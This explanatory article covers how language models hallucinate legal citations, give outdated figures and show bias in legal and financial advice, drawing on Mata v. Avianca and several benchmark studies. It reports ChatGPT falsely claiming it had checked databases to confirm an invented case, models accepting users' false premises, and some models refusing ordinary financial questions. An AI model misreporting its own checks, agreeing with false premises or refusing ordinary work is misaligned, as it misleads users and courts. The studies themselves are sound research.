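# Hallucination, bias and outdated knowledge in legal and financial advice from language models

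## How a language model answers a legal or financial question, and three ways it goes wrong

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a request. People ask them whether a landlord may keep a deposit or how much to pay into a pension, and lawyers use them to find earlier court decisions and draft filings. Many answers are right, but some cite court decisions that never existed, some give outdated tax limits, and some vary with details about the asker that should make no difference. Since 2023, US courts have sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited invented decisions.

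### From a question to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose the text so far reads "The landlord must return the deposit within". The numbers 14, 21 and 30 are all plausible continuations, because American states set different limits and the model's training text contains all of them. The program picks one, perhaps 30, and goes on to "days" without looking up the limit in the tenant's state.

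The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage, pretraining, as predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, with no statements labelled true or false. With enough text, a model reliably learns regular patterns such as spelling, but not rare, arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example), because no pattern predicts them. Law has many such facts, such as the page on which a minor court decision was printed. Developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, but the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

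A model's training text also has a cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing, and the model's knowledge can become less reliable before that date. *Choosing a model*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025 but that its knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. People also keep using a model long after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026, a release on September 1, 2026 and retirement no sooner than September 2027. By then, anything the model learned in training will be at least fifteen months old.

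A model that answers only from what it learned in training is taking a closed-book exam. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, to an open-book exam. A search system first finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer using both the question and the documents. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a closed-book model gives the year that its training makes most probable, which is usually right for a famous case but may be wrong for an obscure one. With retrieval, the system looks up the case in a legal database and passes the record to the model. Newer systems, called agents, repeat these steps many times. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents tools to search the web and court opinions and to read what they found,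 with up to three hours for each question.

Retrieval can give a model information from after its training cutoff, but it also introduces errors. Magesh and colleagues point out that most search systems rank documents by how closely their wording resembles the question, so a passage from the wrong state or decade can rank highly. Even when the model has the right document, it may still give the general rule when an exception applies, because the rule appears far more often in its training text.

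### Why law and money are hard

The answer to most legal questions depends on the place, the date and the facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. One paragraph of the federal appeal rules gives 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but the next gives 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" with a link to the first paragraph therefore cites a real rule on the right topic but is wrong for this person. Taranukhin and Shwartz hold that a source supports a legal claim only if it exists, supports the point, applies to the place and facts, is current on the relevant date and has the legal authority that the answer attributes to it. The last condition matters because a statute is binding,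 while a dissenting judge's opinion or a blog post is not.

Court decisions can also lose their force. In the United States and other common-law countries, a higher court's decision is a precedent, which lower courts must follow in later cases until a court with the power to do so overrules it. The Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* set the test for abortion restrictions until the Court overruled it in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The overruling did not change the text of *Casey* or the thousands of pages that discuss it as good law. Magesh and colleagues found a commercial research tool still giving the *Casey* test. Its answer linked to a real decision that described *Casey* and had not been overturned.

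Financial advice, like legal advice, depends on place and date, but it involves more numbers. Tax bands, contribution limits and benefit thresholds differ between countries and often change every year. Sensible advice also depends on the person's age, debts and income, and on when they will need the money. One wrong figure can cost them money even if the rest of the answer is correct. Suppose a country lets savers put 6,000 a year into a tax-free account and charges a penalty of 6% a year on any excess. A saver who reads that the limit is 7,000, and pays in 7,000, would owe 60 for every year the mistake goes unnoticed.

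### The parts of a case citation

Lawyers identify a court decision by its citation, which shows where to find it. Salisbury University's *Legal Research* guide explains the parts of the citation *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994).

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.* | The two sides, in short form |
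| Volume | 60 | Which book in the series |
| Reporter | F.3d | The series: here the Federal Reporter, third series |
| First page | 913 | Where the decision begins |
| Pinpoint page | 915 | The page that supports the point |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit |
| Year | 1994 | When the court decided the case |

A reporter is a set of books that publishes cases, and each set has its own abbreviation (Georgetown Law Library, *Case Law Research Guide*). The citation format is so regular that a model can easily fabricate a correctly formed citation to a case that does not exist. It can also fabricate a citation by joining a plausible case name to another case's volume and page number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked ChatGPT models for legal documents and received a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348.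 That volume and page number belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Anyone with access to a good legal database can find those two errors by typing in the volume and page. Liu and colleagues list three more that take longer to check: a pinpoint citation to the wrong page, a quotation whose words do not appear in the decision, and a real decision that does not support the point it is cited for, which someone can catch only by reading the case.

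### Hallucination, outdated knowledge and bias

A **hallucination** is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a tenant might ask for a court decision about mould, and the model might cite a nonexistent case, *Harmon v. Delacroix Properties*, with a volume, page and year.

People disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues include any answer that contains a false statement, and also any misgrounded answer, which cites a real source that does not support its claim. Their example is a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. To them, one executive at a legal publisher seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities. Under that narrower definition, a tool that cited the same real but irrelevant case in every answer would never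 count as hallucinating.

**Outdated knowledge** leads a model to make statements that used to be true. Suppose a state raises the limit for its small-claims court from 5,000 to 10,000 dollars in January. In June, someone who is owed 8,000 dollars asks where to sue, and a model whose training data ends before the change cites the statute and replies that the claim is too large for that court. The statute is real and used to set the limit at 5,000 dollars, so a reader who checks an old copy will find that it matches the answer.

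**Bias** is a consistent tendency in the advice that the asker's situation does not justify. Suppose two people with the same income, savings, debts and plans ask how to invest 20,000 dollars, and the model suggests bonds to the one who signs as Susan and shares to the one who signs as David. Advice can also favour one country, as when a saver in Ireland is told about American retirement accounts, or a rule of thumb, such as six months' expenses in cash for everybody. It can also favour the user's own assumption. Magesh and colleagues tested for this with questions built on a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

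Bias is harder to see than the other two failures because Susan's answer and David's may each be defensible when read alone, so testers have to compare answers. Anthropic (2026) tests for political bias with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, and a second model judges whether both answers show similar depth and quality. Testers can use the same design for financial advice by keeping the finances fixed and changing only the name.

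One short answer can go wrong in all three ways. Suppose a renter who moved out five weeks ago writes, "My landlord has sixty days to return the deposit, so I have to wait, right?" The limit in the renter's state was sixty days until last year, when the legislature cut it to thirty. The model replies that sixty days is correct, cites a decision that does not exist, and recommends small-claims court if the money does not arrive. But this state sends deposit disputes to a housing tribunal, and only its larger neighbours use small-claims courts for them. The model may have taken the sixty days from old training text or just agreed with the renter, and the answer alone does not show which. A program that checks citations would flag the invented decision but miss the wrong deadline.

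### What an error rate is a share of

Researchers have measured these failures many times, but their percentages often cannot be compared directly. To see why, suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 15, which is called abstention.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all questions | 70 / 100 | 70% |
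| Wrong answers, of all questions | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Wrong answers, of questions attempted | 15 / 85 | about 18% |
| Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | 15 / 30 | 50% |

Published tests have used each of the last two measures as a "hallucination rate". *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports two rates, one of which leaves abstentions out of the denominator, and this method gives the 18%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions, which gives the 50%. This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. The paper also reports accuracy, which is useful because a model with a higher rate can still give fewer false answers. For example, a second model with 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 declined would have a rate of 80%, but would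 give users about half as many false answers as the first.

The fabrication rate also depends on whether it is measured per citation or per answer. Suppose the 85 attempted answers contain four citations each, and 17 of the 340 citations, or 5%, are fabricated. If each of the 17 is in a different answer, 20% of the answers contain a fabrication, including at least two marked as right. Liu and colleagues report their rate per citation and count only missing cases and mismatched names, so their rate excludes real cases cited for something they never held.

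This choice can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 1.6% of the numbered legal provisions that models cited did not exist and another 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, so the same answers have a fabrication rate below 2% and a citation error rate near 47%. Rates also depend on how a study counts citations that nobody can trace. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) does not count them as fabricated, which lowers its legal rate because legal citations are untraceable far more often than academic ones.

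Legal tests increasingly use all-pass grading, which marks an answer correct only if it meets every item on the examiner's list. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend it in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, on behalf of Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. They argue that a report on a company purchase that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the deal. The lists that Drozdov and colleagues use have about nine items per question. A model that met each of nine items 95% of the time, independently of the others, would be marked correct only 63% of the time. Magesh and colleagues instead label an accurate but partial answer as correct.

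In the invented test, suppose 25 of the 70 right answers leave out an exception that the examiner's list requires. The all-pass score is then 45%. The remaining 55% includes 15 questions that the model didn't answer and 25 that it answered incompletely but without saying anything false, so it is not a hallucination rate.

Test conditions matter as much as how the score is calculated. Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions to keep those that were hard for the leading models, switched off all search and told the models to answer only when confident. Drozdov and colleagues ran the same models on the same questions with and without search tools, so their results show what the tools contributed. Comparing a score without search from one study to a score with search from another doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the tools.

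## Invented court cases and the first measurements, 2023–2024

### Mata v. Avianca

In August 2019 a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. Mata sued in February 2022. The airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, allows only two years to sue. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and American law halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt company. Mata's lawyers therefore argued that the bankruptcy had suspended the two-year limit, and they needed court decisions that supported this.

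The judge later reconstructed how the lawyers got the invented cases (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, taking it for a "super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied with general remarks and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". Each request presupposed that such decisions existed, and ChatGPT made them up.

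Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Castel could not find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed text for eight and reported that the ninth could not be found. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scans of ChatGPT screenshots, with the app's down arrow still visible (*Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, 2023).

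The texts resembled real opinions at a glance, with docket numbers and the names of sitting judges, but reading them revealed obvious flaws. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over a death, turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about being denied boarding on an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. The volume and page number in its citation belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, and some of the decisions it quotes do not exist either. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

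Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it had double-checked, that the case "does indeed exist", and that it was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. It produced a likely continuation of the conversation, and people asked whether they are sure often say they have checked.

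Schwartz gave two accounts of when this exchange took place. In a May affidavit, he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had come before the filings and had misled him. In a June declaration, he said he had asked the question after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the changed account as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also testified that he searched for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it and relied on the case anyway.

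On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He sanctioned them because the lawyers had failed to check the cases and had stood by them after Avianca and the court questioned them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up in March or April. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

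Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the text and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. The publishers replaced the text with an image within days.

### Why people expected the problem to fade

Willison doubted that warnings on ChatGPT's screen would help, since users ignore them, but he thought a good story might. He expected this one to spread and "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin then held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the database has since grown to 2,203 court matters.

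*Mata* became widely known. By June 2026 other courts had cited it 289 times by Lexis's count, as UNC Law Library reports. The publicity may have deterred many lawyers, but the totals in Charlotin's database show that it did not stop filings with hallucinated material. Those totals cannot show how many more there would have been without the publicity, because the database contains only the filings that somebody caught and a court discussed, and the number of people using these tools was rising throughout.

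The other hope was that better models would stop inventing cases. Liu and colleagues describe this as a prevailing argument, and in 2023 some evidence supported it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early test of academic references in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes another test, which found an error rate of over 70% for the oldest of three OpenAI models and under 50% for the newest. Both tests found a steep fall, but they compared only two or three models, and neither covered court decisions. Liu and colleagues later found that the rate for legal citations was no longer falling consistently.

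### Fourteen questions about court decisions

*Mata* could not show how often models get the law wrong. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure this in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 decisions at random from each of the three levels of the US federal courts: the district courts (where cases begin), the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court. They put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which used search.

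The fourteen kinds of question fell into three groups. The easy ones were whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion. The next group required some knowledge of the text: whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a quotation from the opinion, an earlier case it cites, and the year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest covered whether two cases agree, and a case's facts, how it reached the court, its later history, its central legal question and its holding, meaning the rule of law it established.

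Dahl and colleagues could check answers to nine of the fourteen questions automatically against existing databases. No database lists the answers to the other five, so they asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. One model first described an old insurance case as limiting what an insurer owes for a lost ship, and then as deciding when a foreign insurer may sue in federal court, so at least one description must be false. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of answers by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other.

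This method misses mistakes that a model repeats, because the answers don't contradict each other. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation had ended, and its answers contradicted each other in only 8% of cases. But the Supreme Court often sends cases back to lower courts, so some of those consistent answers were probably wrong. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the stored answers about holdings against Westlaw and found only 42 free of hallucination.

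The best-known result is that hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Each rate is a share of all the questions asked that had known answers, with a refusal counted as no hallucination. The first version of *Large Legal Fictions* gave a range of 69% to 88%, with GPT-3.5 at the lower end. The pooled rate averages over large differences between questions, as GPT-4's results show.

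| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did it affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What did it hold? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

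*False answers from GPT-4 as a share of all questions, from Dahl and colleagues. The prompts included three worked examples, except for the last row.*

Affirm or reverse is a choice between two answers, so an error rate near 50% is no better than guessing at random. In the citation row, GPT-4's error rate is lowest for the most obscure courts because it often refused to answer. It declined to give a citation for 73% of district court cases and gave a false one for 27%, so almost none were right.

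The low error rates for the first question are also misleading because every case in that test was real, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. Dahl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with invented cases such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. GPT-3.5, then used in the free version of ChatGPT, had almost never denied that a real case existed, but it confirmed 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of the invented district court cases. Schwartz had asked an earlier version of ChatGPT the same question. GPT-4 confirmed at most 7% of the invented cases, but when the prompt included no examples, it denied that about a fifth of the real cases existed.

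For some questions, the form of the prompt greatly affected the results. When the researchers asked for a quotation from an appeals court decision, GPT-3.5 declined every time. When they put three examples of correct answers before the same request, it supplied a quotation every time, and every one was false. GPT-4 almost always declined without the examples, but with them it invented a quotation in 64% of cases. The headline figures come from the prompts with examples. Dahl and colleagues prefer these because they overcome the models' trained tendency to decline and so reveal what legal knowledge the models contain, and because experienced users often include examples. Users who asked the same models a question without examples would have received more refusals and fewer invented answers.

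### Court level, fame and age

Across the questions with known answers, all four models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Part of that gap comes from the test, because a citation to *U.S. Reports* can only mean the Supreme Court, whereas a citation to the district courts' reporter could mean any of 94 courts. But GPT-4 also named wrong authors and misstated holdings more often for courts below the Supreme Court. Among the appeals courts, the models were most accurate on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and the Second, which includes New York. They were least accurate on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential appeals court, so a court's reputation does not reliably predict a model's accuracy on its decisions.

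Dahl and colleagues measured a case's fame with a score that rises when other well-connected cases cite it. Models made fewer errors on Supreme Court cases with higher scores, but for every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply only in about the top tenth of cases.

Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common for those of 1953 to 1969. A likely reason for the errors on the newest decisions is that later judges and commentators had had less time to write about them. A training cutoff cannot explain these errors, since the sample ended in 2015, years before any of these models came out. When the models could not identify who had written an opinion, they often named one of the same few justices. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice John McLean.

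### False premises and misplaced confidence

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. They asked what a judge had argued in dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and in what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the premise as a hallucination.

| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, courts of appeals | False overruling |
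|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 2 did well because it often denied that the case or the judge existed, though both were real. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four on ordinary questions, yet it described imaginary dissents about twice as often as GPT-3.5. The overruling test was somewhat unfair because the prompt asked for only the year, which left little room to object. The dissent question had no such restriction, and GPT-4 did worse on it.

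An error does less harm if the model is visibly unsure. To test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, Dahl and colleagues took each model's main answer, asked the question ten more times with some randomness, and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error. If nine of the ten repeats match, and answers with that confidence are right half the time, the gap for those answers is 40 percentage points.

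The models were overconfident on average, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but repeated them more consistently than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5, so someone who asked it twice as a check was more likely to be misled. A statistical correction cut the gap to about 3 points for both GPT-4 and Llama 2, but for Llama 2 it did so only by lowering confidence on every question to 30% or less, which would not help a user pick out the good answers.

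### Which findings could outlast the models

These results cover four models, since replaced, that answered from memory about published US federal decisions. The test excluded statutes and state courts, which handle most American civil cases. It also included questions few lawyers need answered, such as who wrote a randomly chosen district court opinion, so 58% is not an estimate of how often a typical legal answer would be wrong.

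The overall rates are the most outdated of these early findings. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and found that the best ones almost never cite nonexistent sections of statutes when answering from memory. Weaker current models still do. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. So, at least for statutes, models can answer from memory without frequently inventing citations.

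Models seem to have more trouble with court decisions than with laws. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models mentioned in their exam answers, and marked 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws as hallucinated. This fits the pattern that Dahl and colleagues found with fame, if a code that every lawyer uses appears in far more training text than any one judgment.

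The same mechanism would make models less reliable on local law than on national law. *Place Matters* (2025) found errors in 56% of answers about Australian family law, which is mostly federal, and in 68% of answers about crime and traffic, which are mostly matters for the state of New South Wales. The subjects also differ, and the researchers could not inspect the training data, so they suggest thin coverage in that data only as a plausible cause. Larger models can learn more of the rarely discussed law, but some laws will always be discussed less than others.

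The false-premise results may also persist in newer models, because the user's question is part of the text that a model continues. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) accept that models have improved greatly since Dahl's test, but they still think the most likely bad outcome for people without a lawyer is that a model builds its answer on the user's own misunderstanding of the law. The rates from 2024 cannot confirm this prediction for current models. But a self-represented litigant is less likely than Schwartz was to know that the question itself is wrong and, without a subscription to a legal database, has fewer ways to check the reply.

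## Connecting models to case databases and company filings, 2023–2026

Retrieval tools find a relevant judgment or annual report and add it to the model's prompt, so the model does not have to reproduce it from training. In late 2023, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, began selling legal tools built on retrieval, and a startup tested the same method on company filings. These tools seldom invent cases, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. More often, they retrieve the wrong document or misstate the contents of the right one.

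### From a search to an answer

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a simple system that would handle an analyst's request for Nestlé's total revenue in 2021.

1. Software cuts the annual report into passages of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 200 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one will usually appear whole in the next.
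2. A second program, an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. It does the same with the analyst's question.
3. The search system compares the lists and keeps the five passages closest to the question.
4. Software pastes those five passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them. Legal tools also add citations.

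The reports in Spörer's test average about 168,000 tokens, which makes roughly 210 passages each. The model sees five of them.

Each step can fail, and Magesh and colleagues found examples of most of these failures in legal tools. The search may miss the right source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, LexisNexis's tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that shares the word "moral". The researchers also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence, but a Thomson Reuters tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have identified the legal issue before searching, but the tool apparently did not.

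The search may also return a source on the right topic that doesn't govern the question, such as a ruling from another court, a dissent or a page that a later law has superseded. The LexisNexis tool cited a case about deadlines in the tax court when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule.

The model can misread even a suitable passage. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

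Finally, the model may answer from memory instead of from the documents it retrieved. A Thomson Reuters tool gave the overruled *Casey* test as current law and cited three articles that all discussed the end of the test. One had the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model probably fell back on its training text, but nobody outside the company can check this.

### Finding a figure and reading it

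Company filings are good for testing a model's search separately from its reading, because many questions about them have one correct number as the answer. In November 2023 the startup Patronus AI published FinanceBench, a set of questions about documents that American companies file with their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. These documents average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

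Confino (2023), in *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC filings*, reported that Patronus put 150 of the questions to several models and varied how much help each received. Using a search of a single database of all the filings, GPT-4-Turbo answered 29 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and did not answer the other 101. With the entire correct filing in its prompt, it answered 118 correctly, and it answered 128 correctly when the researchers also pointed it to the relevant section.

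Giving the model the right document produced 89 more correct answers, and showing it the relevant section produced another 10. The model did not answer the remaining 22 questions correctly even with the evidence in view. The best arrangement is not usable in practice, because someone has to find the right section before giving it to the model.

GPT-4-Turbo also gave slightly more wrong answers when it had more text, 26 instead of 20. Meta's Llama 2, searching the shared database, gave as many correct answers as GPT-4-Turbo (29) but 104 wrong ones. Patronus's researchers argued that a refusal is preferable to a wrong answer, and by that standard GPT-4-Turbo did much better.

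Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still have more trouble finding the right passage than reading it. The University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) describes Financial Touchstone, a test that Jan Spörer built from 2,878 questions on 480 annual reports from around the world. Of eleven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 91.6% of answers correct and invented information in 3.2%. People who answered the same kind of question were right 82.8% of the time. Two-thirds of the models' errors occurred because they failed to find the relevant passage.

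Spörer's August 2026 update covers twenty models and 2,967 questions. The search did not return enough information for 575 of the questions, about one in five. The models averaged 12.0% correct on those questions and 77.9% on the rest. Retrieval accounted for 48.9% of all failures, a smaller share than before, partly because the larger group included more models that were poor at using the retrieved text.

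Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy in the update, at 88.4%, but that figure excludes the questions on which the search failed. Claude models got 12% to 13% of those questions right, and including them lowers Opus 4.6's accuracy to about 74%, below the human score of 82.8%, which covers all questions. Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers in the test, including its own. The human score is biased upward, because the annotators had weeks to work and were told to double-check everything. Spörer regards it as an upper limit for working analysts.

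The hallucination rates need similar care. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.08% and Mistral 3's was 13.0%, but under the new grading rules a figure copied from the wrong row or year counts as an error and not as a hallucination. An investor who receives last year's profit labelled as this year's has still received a false number. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 76.6% of questions correctly, so its near-zero rate doesn't mean that its figures were nearly always right. (Spörer had also rewritten the questions, so this score is not comparable with the 91.6% from 2025.)

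Accuracy also depends on what the question asks for. All twenty models correctly gave Toyota's legal form, which its report states plainly. Only two could list Unilever's five growth areas, because the retrieved passages also described its three formal reporting divisions and most models confused the divisions with the growth areas. Two models gave the correct revenue growth for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender whose report spreads its figures over several tables, and six invented a number.

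Search has proved hard to improve without drawbacks. Spörer found that fetching ten passages instead of five did not help enough to justify the change. In a separate study described by the University of St. Gallen, researchers had a model map each report by linking facts such as business areas and their revenues, then searched the map and its summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its hallucination rate rose by 6.1. The researchers suspect that the summaries sometimes confused the model.

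Retrieved text can lead a model to refuse a question. Three DeepSeek models refused five ordinary financial questions about the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Chinese models gave refusals of this kind in only 18 of nearly 24,000 attempts.

### The "hallucination-free" tools of 2024

Legal publishers promised more than these results would support. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval, as used in Westlaw's tool, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim, so Magesh and colleagues tested the products that spring.

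The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, for instance because courts disagreed or a precedent had been overturned. Another 22 questions contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. The researchers pasted each question by hand into three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. They also put the questions to GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up.

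Lawyers then graded each answer for correctness and grounding. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or was misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited nothing for its main points. They counted the rest as accurate. To check the grading, another lawyer regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
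|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over one in six |

*Shares of all 202 questions, from Magesh and colleagues.*

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it often failed to give a complete answer. About half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. On this measure, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 without any documents.

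Westlaw's poor result is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer fails if it contains one false statement, and longer answers are more likely to contain one. Lawyers might still think this rule is fair, because they have to check the whole answer.

The researchers inferred the causes of error by comparing each answer with the documents the tool displayed, and the causes appeared to differ between the products. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Its search often found relevant cases that the model then misinterpreted. Its answers included the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* and a false claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.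 The St. Gallen finding that models read well and search badly therefore doesn't apply to every legal tool. Finding a revenue figure in a table is easier than working out what a court decided in an opinion that also sets out the losing side's arguments.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation, which made the error harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's own system flagged as bad law. If so, users saw the overruled rule without the warning that should have come with it.

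The tools handled false premises better than the results for GPT-4 and its contemporaries in *Large Legal Fictions* would suggest. They were more accurate on these questions than on any other kind, and agreement with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinated answers. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited decisions to show that only intentional action can. GPT-4 also corrected many of the false premises without any documents, so retrieval probably does not fully explain the tools' accuracy on these questions.

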